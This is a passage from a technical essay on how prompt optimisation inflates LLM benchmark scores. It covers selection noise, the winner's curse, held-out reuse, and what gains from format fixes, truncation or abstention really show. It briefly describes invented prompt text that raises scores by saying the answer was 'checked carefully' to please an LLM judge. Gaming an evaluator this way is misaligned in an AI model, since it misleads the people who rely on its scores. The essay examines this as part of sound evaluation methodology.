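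A simpler remedy is to publish each model's default and optimised scores, as in the table of A and B. Readers can then compare the models on either basis and notice if a score is missing. The extra cost is often small. Aali and colleagues paid less than $10 for their most expensive optimisation run, though MIPROv2 also added about 1,800 tokens to each prompt, compared with 164 for step-by-step reasoning. Two scores per model still don't show whether an optimised prompt is better in general or suits only its own model. To find out, the evaluator has to run A's optimised prompt on B and B's on A, as Lesort and colleagues did. If B scored 82% with A's prompt, the search for B had missed a good prompt, and B's optimised score of 79% was too low.

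Averaging over many prompts gives up the search for the best one and estimates how a model does with a typical prompt. Suppose that two models answer the same $N$ questions under the same $K$ prompts, once each, and that the prompts and questions are random draws from larger pools. The general effects of prompts and questions then cancel out of the gap between the models, and the variance that remains is

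$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{KN}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{mp}$ is the variance of the interaction between model and prompt, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ is the variance of the interaction between model and item, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variance, including run-to-run noise. With a single prompt, adding questions to the benchmark does not shrink the first term. If prompts typically raise or lower a model's score by 3 points beyond their general effect, this term alone gives the gap a standard error of about 4.2 points, enough to hide B's lead in the example. Averaging over twenty prompts reduces it to about 0.9.

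Averaging scores over a pool of prompts is meaningful only if the pool contains the right prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that the variants differ only in wording and keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. It recommends reporting the effects of temperature and scoring method separately, because averaging within one design does not remove them. By this rule, Aali and colleagues' step-by-step prompt is not a variant of HELM's baseline, and averaging the two would hide the most important difference in their data. *Brittlebench* (2026) also separates sources of variance, splitting it into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation so that readers can see which are large.

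Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend testing embedding models with several prompts. This approach probably suits public leaderboards best, because users will write all sorts of prompts and contributors have a reason to pick one that raises their model's score. It is less suitable for a company choosing a model for one product, since the average includes many prompts the company would never use.

Parupudi proposes to publish the whole range of scores and to disclose the scoring method first, which is sensible and takes little work. He also suggests comparing two models only on questions where neither model's result changes under any of the 26 settings. Neighbouring models in his ranking were practically tied on those questions, and he concludes that the data do not really support their order. That conclusion is too strong. Each pair had only 72 to 336 such questions out of 3,679, and these are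 likely to be very easy or very hard for each model. Two models of similar ability will nearly always agree on questions like that. The questions that could distinguish them lie near the limit of what the models can do, where a change of format is most likely to change the result, and the proposed test excludes those questions.

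## Inflation from keeping the best of many prompts

Giving every model the same prompt search makes a comparison fairer, but the winning scores still tend to be too high, because each search keeps the highest of several noisy scores.

Suppose a model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly with any of ten prompts. On a selection set of 100 questions, each prompt's score would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 77%. On new questions, the winning prompt would score about 70%, so an evaluator who published the selection score would overstate the model's accuracy by about seven points, even without doing anything dishonest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the lot's value.

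Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measure the error in two ways. Inflation is a prompt's score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set. Overstatement is the gain over the seed prompt on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set, which equals the winner's inflation minus the seed's. For example, a seed might score 60% on the selection set and 64% on the held-out set because the selection items are harder, while the winner scores 75% and 68%. The winner's inflation is 7 points, but its gain over the seed is 15 points on the selection set and only 4 on the held-out set, so the overstatement is 11 points. The two measures can differ widely when the selection set is small. In one experiment with 16 selection items, the seed's own inflation ranged from −30 to +7 points, depending on which items were drawn.

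### The size of the chance gain

The ten-prompt example overstates the inflation, because real candidates all answer the same questions. A hard question lowers every score, so it doesn't affect the choice between prompts. The choice depends on the questions where a candidate and the seed get different marks.

Let $d_i$ be the candidate's mark on question $i$ minus the seed's mark, and let $\sigma_\Delta$ be the standard deviation of $d_i$ across questions. If a candidate changes the result on 10% of questions, half of them for the better, $\sigma_\Delta$ is about 0.32. The expected gain from luck alone follows in three steps:

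1. The measured gain is the mean of $d_i$ over the $n$ selection items, and its standard error is $\sigma_\Delta/\sqrt{n}$.
2. If no candidate is truly better or worse than the seed, each measured gain is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation.
3. The search keeps the largest of $k$ such draws. If $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$, then

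$$\text{chance gain} = \frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\,\kappa_k$$

Giummarra and colleagues replace $\kappa_k$ with the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. This is really an upper limit. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t\kappa_k}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_j Z_j}\big]\ \le\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_j}\big]\ =\ k\,e^{t^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\kappa_k \le (\ln k)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln k}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. For the number of candidates in a typical prompt search, this bound is well above the true value of $\kappa_k$.

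| Candidates $k$ | Exact factor $\kappa_k$ | $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 9 | 1.49 | 2.10 | 41% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 31% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |

In one of Giummarra and colleagues' searches, GEPA compared nine candidates on 100 selection items. $\sigma_\Delta$ was 0.181, so the standard error of a gain was 1.81 points. The shortcut gives a chance gain of 3.8 points, and the exact factor gives 2.7. Giummarra and colleagues also simulated the search without assuming a normal distribution. They shifted the real differences to have a mean of zero, flipped their signs at random, kept the best of nine simulated candidates, and repeated this 20,000 times. The median chance gain was 2.6 points, close to the 2.7 from the exact factor.

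The gain from chance grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates instead of nine, it would rise from 2.7 to 5.9 points. Quadrupling the size of the selection set would halve the gain.

Real searches depart from these assumptions because candidates are often rewrites of one prompt and tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 44% to 60% of the variance in a measured gain was specific to the candidate. The rest came from chance variation in the current prompt's score, which shifts every candidate's gain equally. Only the candidate-specific part affects which one wins, so the formula should use roughly 0.7 times the standard error.

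Candidates can also differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise specific to each candidate has a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. With four candidates and $s$ and $e$ both equal to 3 points, the winner will lead the average by about 4.4 points on the selection set, and half of that lead will disappear on new questions.

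Even a search with a single candidate can overstate a gain if it accepts the candidate only when its score beats the current prompt's. A candidate that is truly 3 points worse, with a standard error of 3 points on the measured difference, passes about one time in six. When it passes, its measured gain averages 1.6 points, which is 4.6 points too high.

### Four searches compared with chance

Giummarra and colleagues tested two models under four conditions: a minimal one-line prompt, a prompt from GEPA, the minimal prompt with a skill file from SkillOpt, and a prompt written by hand. SkillOpt edits a document of advice placed before the question, and keeps an edit only if it beats the best selection score so far. The researchers scored each condition on the same held-out questions, 500 from HotpotQA and 250 from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. They started both optimisers from the minimal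 prompt because neither had improved on a hand-tuned one in a pilot, so the design favours large gains.

For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, they compared the selection gain of each of the four searches with the simulated gain from luck, both in points.

| Search | Items | Candidates | Median from luck | 95th percentile from luck | Selection gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
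| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

GEPA on MATH-500 was the only search to beat the 95th percentile and the only one with a clear held-out gain. SkillOpt's 6-point gain on the same benchmark is less impressive because SkillOpt had half as many items and made 20 attempts. GEPA's MATH-500 gains are on a composite score that also rewards correctly formatted answers and completed requests, so not all of the 4.4 points reflect better mathematics.

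Four cases are too few to establish a threshold, and the second model, Qwen3.8-27B, is a counterexample. SkillOpt raised its selection score on HotpotQA from 62.0% to 77.6%, but its held-out score fell by 3.2 points. With 100 items and 20 candidates, luck would produce a 15.6-point gain on average only if $\sigma_\Delta$ were about 0.84, meaning most questions switched between right and wrong. Selection noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The formula does not cover other causes, such as failures of the local server, and Giummarra and colleagues did not save a simulation for this model.

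Luck may also account for part of the 5% to 20% gap between OPRO's training and test accuracy. A default run compares up to 1,600 instructions on the same items. If a typical instruction changed the result on 16% of the items in the GSM8K sample, luck could raise the best instruction's training accuracy by up to about 8 points.

### Inflation over many rounds

The formula describes one choice on fresh items, but optimisers reuse the same selection set over many rounds. Hu and Tang studied this reuse by having a model repeatedly rewrite its own instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the model receives its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. A greedy loop adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current one on the selection set. They measured the true effect on 600 held-out items.

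They pre-registered their main study, fixing the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and two classification tests, TREC (50 types of question) and Banking77 (77 kinds of customer request). They repeated each greedy loop eight times with 16, 64 or 256 selection items. The failed questions came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the scoring without giving the model more to learn from.

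| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 ($p = 0.058$). On TREC, the loops with 16 items also produced worse prompts, gaining 6 to 10 points less on held-out questions than the loops with 256.

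The prediction that a larger selection set would bring larger real gains failed on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points. Another prediction was based on exploratory runs on Banking77, where greedy loops had made the model worse. In the new runs with 16 items, the greedy loops ended only 0.6 points below the seed, within the margin of error, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. The remaining two hypotheses were about stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, and neither rule beat the greedy one.

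Most rewrites make the instruction worse. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. When the selection set is small, some of the harmful rewrites are adopted anyway. With 16 selection items, the measured gains for prompts adopted in the first round were too high by an average of 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 that their statistical model predicted. The close match is partly luck, because the model's predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions, and these errors offset each other in the average.

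After the first round, the overstatement per adopted prompt was 5.2 points, smaller than the predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest that when a prompt scores well by luck, later prompts have to beat its inflated score, an effect they call lock-in. Lock-in would block some harmful rewrites, but also some good ones. They couldn't tell how much improvement was lost this way, because most of the possible missed improvements were smaller than the margin of error.

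Selection also inflated scores in a follow-up that replaced Qwen2.5, an old model, with Qwen3.5-4B, and replaced the one-sentence seeds with an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. With 16 selection items, the average gain on TREC was 14.8 points on the selection set and −1.5 points on held-out items. On Banking77, the figures were 11.7 and 0.2. A good starting prompt leaves less room for real improvement, so almost all of the gain that the search then finds is due to chance. The researchers added half of these runs after seeing the first results, which makes the exact significance levels unreliable, but the effect was in the same direction in both halves.

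### The same effect in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran two of the standard optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the prompts. GEPA was limited to 1,000 scored answers, and MIPROv2 ran 24 trials on the full selection set. The table shows the average gain over the seed prompt in points.

| Optimiser and task | Selection gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Selection gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
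|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's selection gain on TREC was twice the real gain, and most of its gain on Banking77 was not real. The validation score an optimiser prints at the end of a run is therefore a poor figure to publish. This doesn't undermine Agrawal and colleagues' published results for GEPA, which came from separate test sets.

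A larger selection set helped MIPROv2 find a better prompt on TREC but made no difference to GEPA, probably because of the limit on answers. Scoring a candidate on 256 items takes sixteen times as many answers as scoring it on 16, and with a limit of 1,000, GEPA found only three candidates using the large set. Even with 2,250 answers, it found only nine, compared with 91 using the small set, and the held-out gains were still about the same. The overstatement with 16 items remained large, at 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. A search on few items can therefore produce a good prompt with a very misleading score.

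The formula for the chance gain underestimates the inflation in GEPA. Wherever the inflation was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA's pool of prompts has already been selected using the same items, which the formula does not account for.

### How often the best prompt changes

Luck also affects which prompt wins. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU. They tested the prompts with three small open models on random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 questions, drawing five subsets of each size. Even with 200 questions, the five subsets produced three to five different winners for every combination of model and task. For Mistral on MMLU, each subset produced a different winner.

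The overall order of the prompts was more stable. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K with 200 questions, the rank correlation between subsets averaged 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement), yet the most frequent winner came first in only two of the five subsets. Small samples can identify the bad prompts but can't separate the few at the top.

This may not matter much to someone who only wants a good prompt, because the top prompts are often almost equally good. It matters more when the selection set is tiny. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs on TREC with 16 selection items, the best prompt in the pool scored about 5 points higher on held-out data than the chosen one, on average. That gap is itself somewhat inflated, because it uses the highest held-out score among a dozen prompts.

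Du and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for variability from each prompt's average score before choosing one. They tested this by choosing a prompt on four subsets and scoring it on the fifth. Across 18 combinations of model, task and subset size, the penalty raised the score in six, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in eight. The largest improvement, for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, was from 22.8% to 31.2%, but with 100 questions the penalty lowered the same model's score from 29.4% to 27.4%. Five subsets are too few to show whether the method helps overall.

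### When a held-out set becomes a selection set

A held-out set protects against inflation only if its scores don't influence the choice of prompt. Suppose a team runs an optimiser, scores the finished prompt on 200 held-out questions, is disappointed, changes a setting and tries again. After twenty attempts it publishes the best result. The optimiser never used those questions, but the team used them to choose between twenty prompts. With a $\sigma_\Delta$ of 0.3, the chance gain is about 4 points, the same as from a selection set of 200 questions. The same inflation occurs when twenty teams each submit one prompt to a public benchmark and readers look only at the top entry.

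Inflation can be worse if people use earlier scores to construct later attempts. If somebody submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best set will score about 54%. But the person can also reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote over all 100 sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 60%, even though the person used no knowledge of the subject. Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions in 2015. On a test of $n$ questions, the error from picking the best of $k$ fixed attempts grows like $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$, while the error from this attack grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

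Blum and Hardt's remedy was a leaderboard that releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. In the same year, Dwork and colleagues proposed the "reusable holdout", which returns the training score if it roughly matches the held-out score, and otherwise returns the held-out score with noise added. Both methods limit what people can learn about the hidden items, so developers also get less feedback on small improvements.

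Reuse has often harmed rankings less than this theory allows. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs that researchers had used for years. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes how Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the same process as the old one and ran years of published models on it. In their 2019 paper, accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If the top models had led because of overfitting, they should have dropped the most.

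One explanation is that successful models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Similar models have a small $\sigma_\Delta$ in the formula, so their scores differ less by chance.

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of that paper and of Blum and Hardt's, does not hold that reuse is harmless. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him as calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and reports that he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. The summary of his later book on why benchmarks worked, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that benchmarks drove past progress but are now in crisis.

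The history of ImageNet gives little reason to trust scores from prompt searches, mainly because ImageNet's usual test set is much larger, at 50,000 images. With a $\sigma_\Delta$ of 0.3, choosing the best of 1,000 equally good models on it would add about 0.4 points to the top score by chance. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it would add almost 7. The ImageNet result also concerns the ranking of the models, which held even though every score dropped by more than ten points. That isn't much help to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model really answers 80% of questions correctly.

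### What the remedies cost

The most reliable remedy is to score the seed and the chosen prompt on items not used in the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends separate steps for exploring, selecting and evaluating prompts, and a target level of accuracy fixed before the work starts. The target gives researchers a reason to stop before they over-tune the prompt. Labelled items are usually the main expense, because experts often have to write the answers. Each item set aside for the final check also leaves one fewer for the search.

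Even a small check on unused items can reduce this error. Across 151 of their runs with 16 selection items, Hu and Tang found that the gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. Scoring the seed and the current prompt on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This check took 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number used in the search. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so a single check of this size often can't show whether a prompt helped. In runs with 256 selection items, the gain measured on the selection set had a smaller typical error than the 64-item check (4.7 points against 6.7), though it was still biased upwards.

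If nobody set any items aside, an evaluator can make a rough correction using the scores recorded during the search. SIREN, a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues, may be more suitable for publishing a confidence interval. According to Hu and Tang, it uses held-out splits to estimate how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying a prompt performs, assuming the shortlist is fixed and the selection is stable.

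Enlarging the selection set reduces inflation, but each candidate prompt then takes more model calls to score. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, describe a compromise called successive halving. With a budget of 3,840 answers, it would score 64 prompts on 10 items, keep the better half, score those 32 on 20 items, and so on until one is left. A good prompt can drop out early through bad luck, so their own method repeats the process with different starting numbers of prompts and items. They report that it found better prompts than the rival methods they tested, using the same number of model calls. It still returns the prompt with the best validation score, so the published figure has to come from items that weren't used to select the prompt.

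Using a new selection set in every round would stop luck from earlier rounds from accumulating, but it requires many more labelled items. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items and got a real gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with a reused set. With new sets, the loop adopted twice as many new prompts, and a larger share of them were harmful, although three runs of each kind are too few to be sure of that difference.

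Stricter acceptance rules have so far helped little over whole searches. PACE (Shawn, 2026) works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. Each question that only the new prompt answers correctly multiplies the stake by 1.5, each question that only the old prompt answers correctly halves it, and the search adopts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20. If the two prompts are equally good, the expected stake never rises above 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This guarantee no longer holds if the candidate is already the best of several or if the items have been used before.

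PACE also needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with only 16 items. Hu and Tang tested it on single decisions with 16 fresh items. It avoided greedy acceptance's average loss of about half a point per decision, but gained almost nothing because it rejected nearly every candidate.

In complete searches with 16 items, accepting prompts by an ordinary significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on TREC. Another rule selected a prompt on half of the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Across all settings, this rule ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, and a rule calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. When the search budget is small, greedy acceptance followed by a separate held-out test seems the better use of it.

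Smaller gains require a larger test. With a $\sigma_\Delta$ of 0.3, a 3-point gain is two standard errors above zero on a test of 400 items, about twice as many as GPQA Diamond has.

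## What a gain on unseen questions does and does not show

An evaluator who sets aside enough questions can show that an optimised prompt raises a model's score, but it is harder to say what the extra points measure. Suppose one physics question on a test is how far away lightning was if the thunder arrived six seconds after the flash, and the answer in the key is 2058 metres. The table gives four invented additions to the prompt that could raise the score on questions like this one.

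| Added to the prompt | Why the score rises | Does the gain show ability the model already had? |
|---|---|---|
| "Check that the units agree at every step." | The model catches its own slips | Yes, though it doesn't use this ability unprompted |
| "Give the answer as a whole number of metres." | The marking program accepts 2058 but had rejected "2.06 km" | The ability was there, but the model was already using it |
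| "Sound travels through air at 343 metres per second." | The prompt supplies a fact the model lacked | Only the ability to use the fact |
| "Say that you have checked the result carefully." | Another language model marks the replies and prefers confident ones | No |

All four gains could hold up on a held-out set, as long as it contains other questions about sound. People who treat any such gain as evidence of capability are relying on an argument like this:

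1. The optimised prompt scores higher than the seed prompt on questions that played no part in the search, by more than luck would explain.
2. A higher score means that the model gave more correct answers.
3. Whatever made those answers correct came from the model.
4. So the gain measures ability that the model already had.

The argument works for the advice about units but fails for the advice about whole metres. There the second premise is false, because the score rose without the model giving more correct answers. The old score was too low because the program couldn't read correct answers. The second premise also fails for the sentence written to please the judge, where the new score is too high because the judge rewards empty assurances. In the speed-of-sound example, the model does give more correct answers, but the third premise fails because whoever wrote the prompt supplied part of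 what those answers needed.

### Gains from finished and readable answers

Giummarra and colleagues divide the possible gains from a prompt into three layers: whether the model works out the right answer (content and reasoning), whether it turns that into a complete answer in a form the marking program accepts, and whether the request to the server succeeds. The first layer doesn't separate better reasoning from facts supplied in the prompt. They needed no layer for judges because a fixed program did all the marking.

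On 250 held-out questions from MATH-500, GEPA's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Both gains remained significant after a correction for the study's eight main comparisons. To find out where DeepSeek's 5.6-point gain came from, the researchers read every answer whose mark had changed.

| What changed for DeepSeek | Questions | Effect on the score |
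|---|---|---|
| The old prompt produced no readable answer, the new one a correct answer | 12 | +4.8 points |
| The old answer was equivalent to the key but in another format | 6 | +2.4 points |
| A correct answer became missing, cut off or wrong | 4 | −1.6 points |

The format cases included answers of "106" where the key had "106°", and "E" where the key had "(E)". The audit found no case in which the new prompt corrected demonstrably wrong mathematics.

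The 12 unreadable answers are harder to classify than the six format cases. In each, the model used up its 4,096-token limit without giving a visible answer, and nobody can inspect its reasoning. The new prompt told the model to output only the boxed answer, and its average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. Finishing within the limit is a useful ability, but a higher limit might have brought the same gain with the old prompt. Rerunning those 12 questions with a higher limit would help test this.

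For Qwen, 22 questions went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. One request failed under each prompt, so server failures can't explain the difference. Giummarra and colleagues treat this as a gain in correctness, but don't claim that the hidden reasoning improved. However, they counted a request as successful whenever the server returned a response, even if it had no readable answer. All 250 of DeepSeek's requests with the old prompt counted as successful, including 12 without a readable answer. Qwen's new prompt also had rules about boxed answers, exact forms and avoiding endless searches, and it shortened the model's output. Without a similar audit, we can't rule out that Qwen's gain has the same causes as DeepSeek's.

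An earlier run with Qwen illustrates the third layer. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 80.4% with the minimal prompt and 85.2% with GEPA's, a difference of 12 questions. But 40 requests failed with the minimal prompt and 26 with GEPA's. Every failed request scored zero, so the 14 fewer failures could account for the whole gain.

On HotpotQA, where neither optimiser helped, even the hand-written prompt lowered scores by 2.1 points for DeepSeek and 2.4 for Qwen. These scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct answer can lose points for its wording. SkillOpt's advice for DeepSeek encouraged it to include qualifiers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". Most readers would accept either, but the longer answer scores lower if the reference is just the number. The 6.2-point loss may therefore be due more to formatting than to wrong answers.

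A prompt can also change how often a model abstains. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used a GEPA-style search on a panel of three agents that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The panel may abstain, but the scoring counts an abstention as an error. The best prompt raised accuracy on 120 held-out items from 53.3% to 59.2%. The gain came from seven items on which the panel had abstained under the old prompt and gave the correct answer under the new one. No item went from correct to incorrect. The new prompt told one agent to treat missing support as "not grounded" instead of abstaining.

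When an abstention scores zero, a guess can only help. The gain therefore shows a different threshold for answering, with little sign of new skill at judging evidence. Forty-nine items stayed wrong under every prompt tested. The gain is also uncertain. It isn't significant after correcting for the seven alternatives Ji tried, though a second set of 120 items gave a similar gain of 5 points.

### A gain scored by other language models

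Some tasks have no short answer that a program can match. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied a system that searches a fixed collection of articles and writes a report with citations. One agent plans the work and writes the report, and another searches. GEPA rewrote both agents' system prompts using 24 training tasks and 24 selection tasks.

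The score for each task is

$$R = g\,(w_1 \ell + w_2 r + w_3 f + w_4 n)$$

where $g$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other quantities are the quality of the links ($\ell$), the relevance of the cited pages ($r$), how well they support the specific claims ($f$) and the numbering of the citations ($n$), each with a fixed weight. Language models judge relevance and support, and they also decide whether an answer is correct when simpler text matching can't.

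On 500 held-out tasks, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.051 to 0.107. The researchers kept all questions from the same article together, so the test shared no topics with the training or selection tasks. Two further searches gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112. Luck is unlikely to explain all three results, although the first search's gain of 0.202 on the selection tasks was much too high an estimate of its gain on held-out tasks.

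Most of the improvement was in citations. In a detailed analysis of 200 of the tasks, the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%, while the score for factual support rose from 0.53 to 0.62. The new prompts told the agents to attach one citation to each claim and to check that the cited page supported it. The agents could presumably do this before, but nobody had told them to. With the new prompts, the agents also used about 32% more tokens per question, so part of the gain may have come from extra reading.

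The optimiser had also copied training questions and their answers into the prompts, where they made up 52% of one prompt and 39% of the other. These passages can't have contributed much to the gain on unrelated topics, and they didn't help on the training questions either. On those 24 questions, the new prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. The agents could already find most of the answers by searching.

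A second judge offers some protection against prompts that raise only the first judge's scores. The agent, the optimiser's model and the original judges all came from OpenAI, so Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They got a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. That is some evidence against favouritism towards OpenAI's models, but 12 tasks are very few, and judges from different companies can share a weakness. One author also labelled a small sample of citations by hand. The judge of factual support agreed with 80% of these labels, and in seven of its nine errors it accepted a source that didn't support the claim.

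When the optimiser received comments on each part of the score, the score on 120 held-out tasks rose by an average of 0.075. When it received only a single number, the score fell by an average of 0.021. Each average covers just two searches, so the exact sizes mean little. The comments could have helped by pointing out real faults in the reports or by revealing the judges' habits, and a high score from the same judges can't show which.

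A gain is more suspect when the same model writes the prompts and judges the results. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) tested an optimiser on PUPA, a benchmark where a model must remove personal details from a request before passing it to an outside model. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 44.7% to 71.1% on 38 held-out items. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and also judged the quality of the final answers, which made up half of the score. The other half depended on whether specific personal details appeared word for word in the rewritten request, so a paraphrased detail would not count as a leak. The prompt may not have exploited either weakness, but someone would have to read the rewritten requests to rule that out.

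### Prompts that help only some models or tasks

A prompt that helps one model on unseen questions may not help another, as in the chess study. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested optimised prompts on 230 held-out questions about future events. A program that answers 50% to every question scores 0, and one that repeats the Metaculus community's forecasts scores 38.8, the highest possible. The margins in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

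| Model | Control prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

GPT-4.1-nano started below zero, so answering 50% every time would have raised its score by six points without any forecasting skill. The first optimised prompt did about as well. The second did better, so the model's forecasts moved closer to the community's. The score doesn't use actual outcomes, so the forecasts may not have moved closer to the truth by the same amount.

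For DeepSeek-R1, neither optimised prompt beat the control, though the intervals overlap. Wilson also tested the two best prompts from a search on GPT-4.1. They beat the control prompt on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but not on DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Sonnet 4. o4-mini is a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek-R1's lengthy reasoning, which might reduce its need for advice, does not by itself explain why o4-mini gained and DeepSeek-R1 did not. These are preliminary results on older models, and some of the differences may be noise.

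The same kind of edit can also help on one task and hurt on another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy searches across 11 benchmarks. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy when the optimiser made that edit with the change when it didn't. Optimisers tend to edit long prompts differently from short ones, for example, which could bias the comparison, so Gong and Wen gave more weight to edits that were unlikely given the earlier prompt, the model and the task. Four associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

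| Edit | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Asking for a brief or simple answer | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant material | Tasks done in a fixed sequence | −6.0 points |
| Asking the model to monitor its own reasoning | Tasks done in a fixed sequence | +6.2 points |

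Gong and Wen present these as associations, not causes. An optimiser often adds warnings because a prompt is already failing, and it usually changes several things at once. The mathematics result depends heavily on one dataset, MultiArith, where the average loss before weighting was 27.7 points over 64 cases, compared with 1.9 points over 14 cases on GSM8K. A drop that large on simple arithmetic could come from answers the marking program couldn't read. One added instruction called for "both outputs" to explain the solution, which might have put extra words where the program expected a number. Starting accuracy in mathematics averaged 97%, which left little room for any edit to help.

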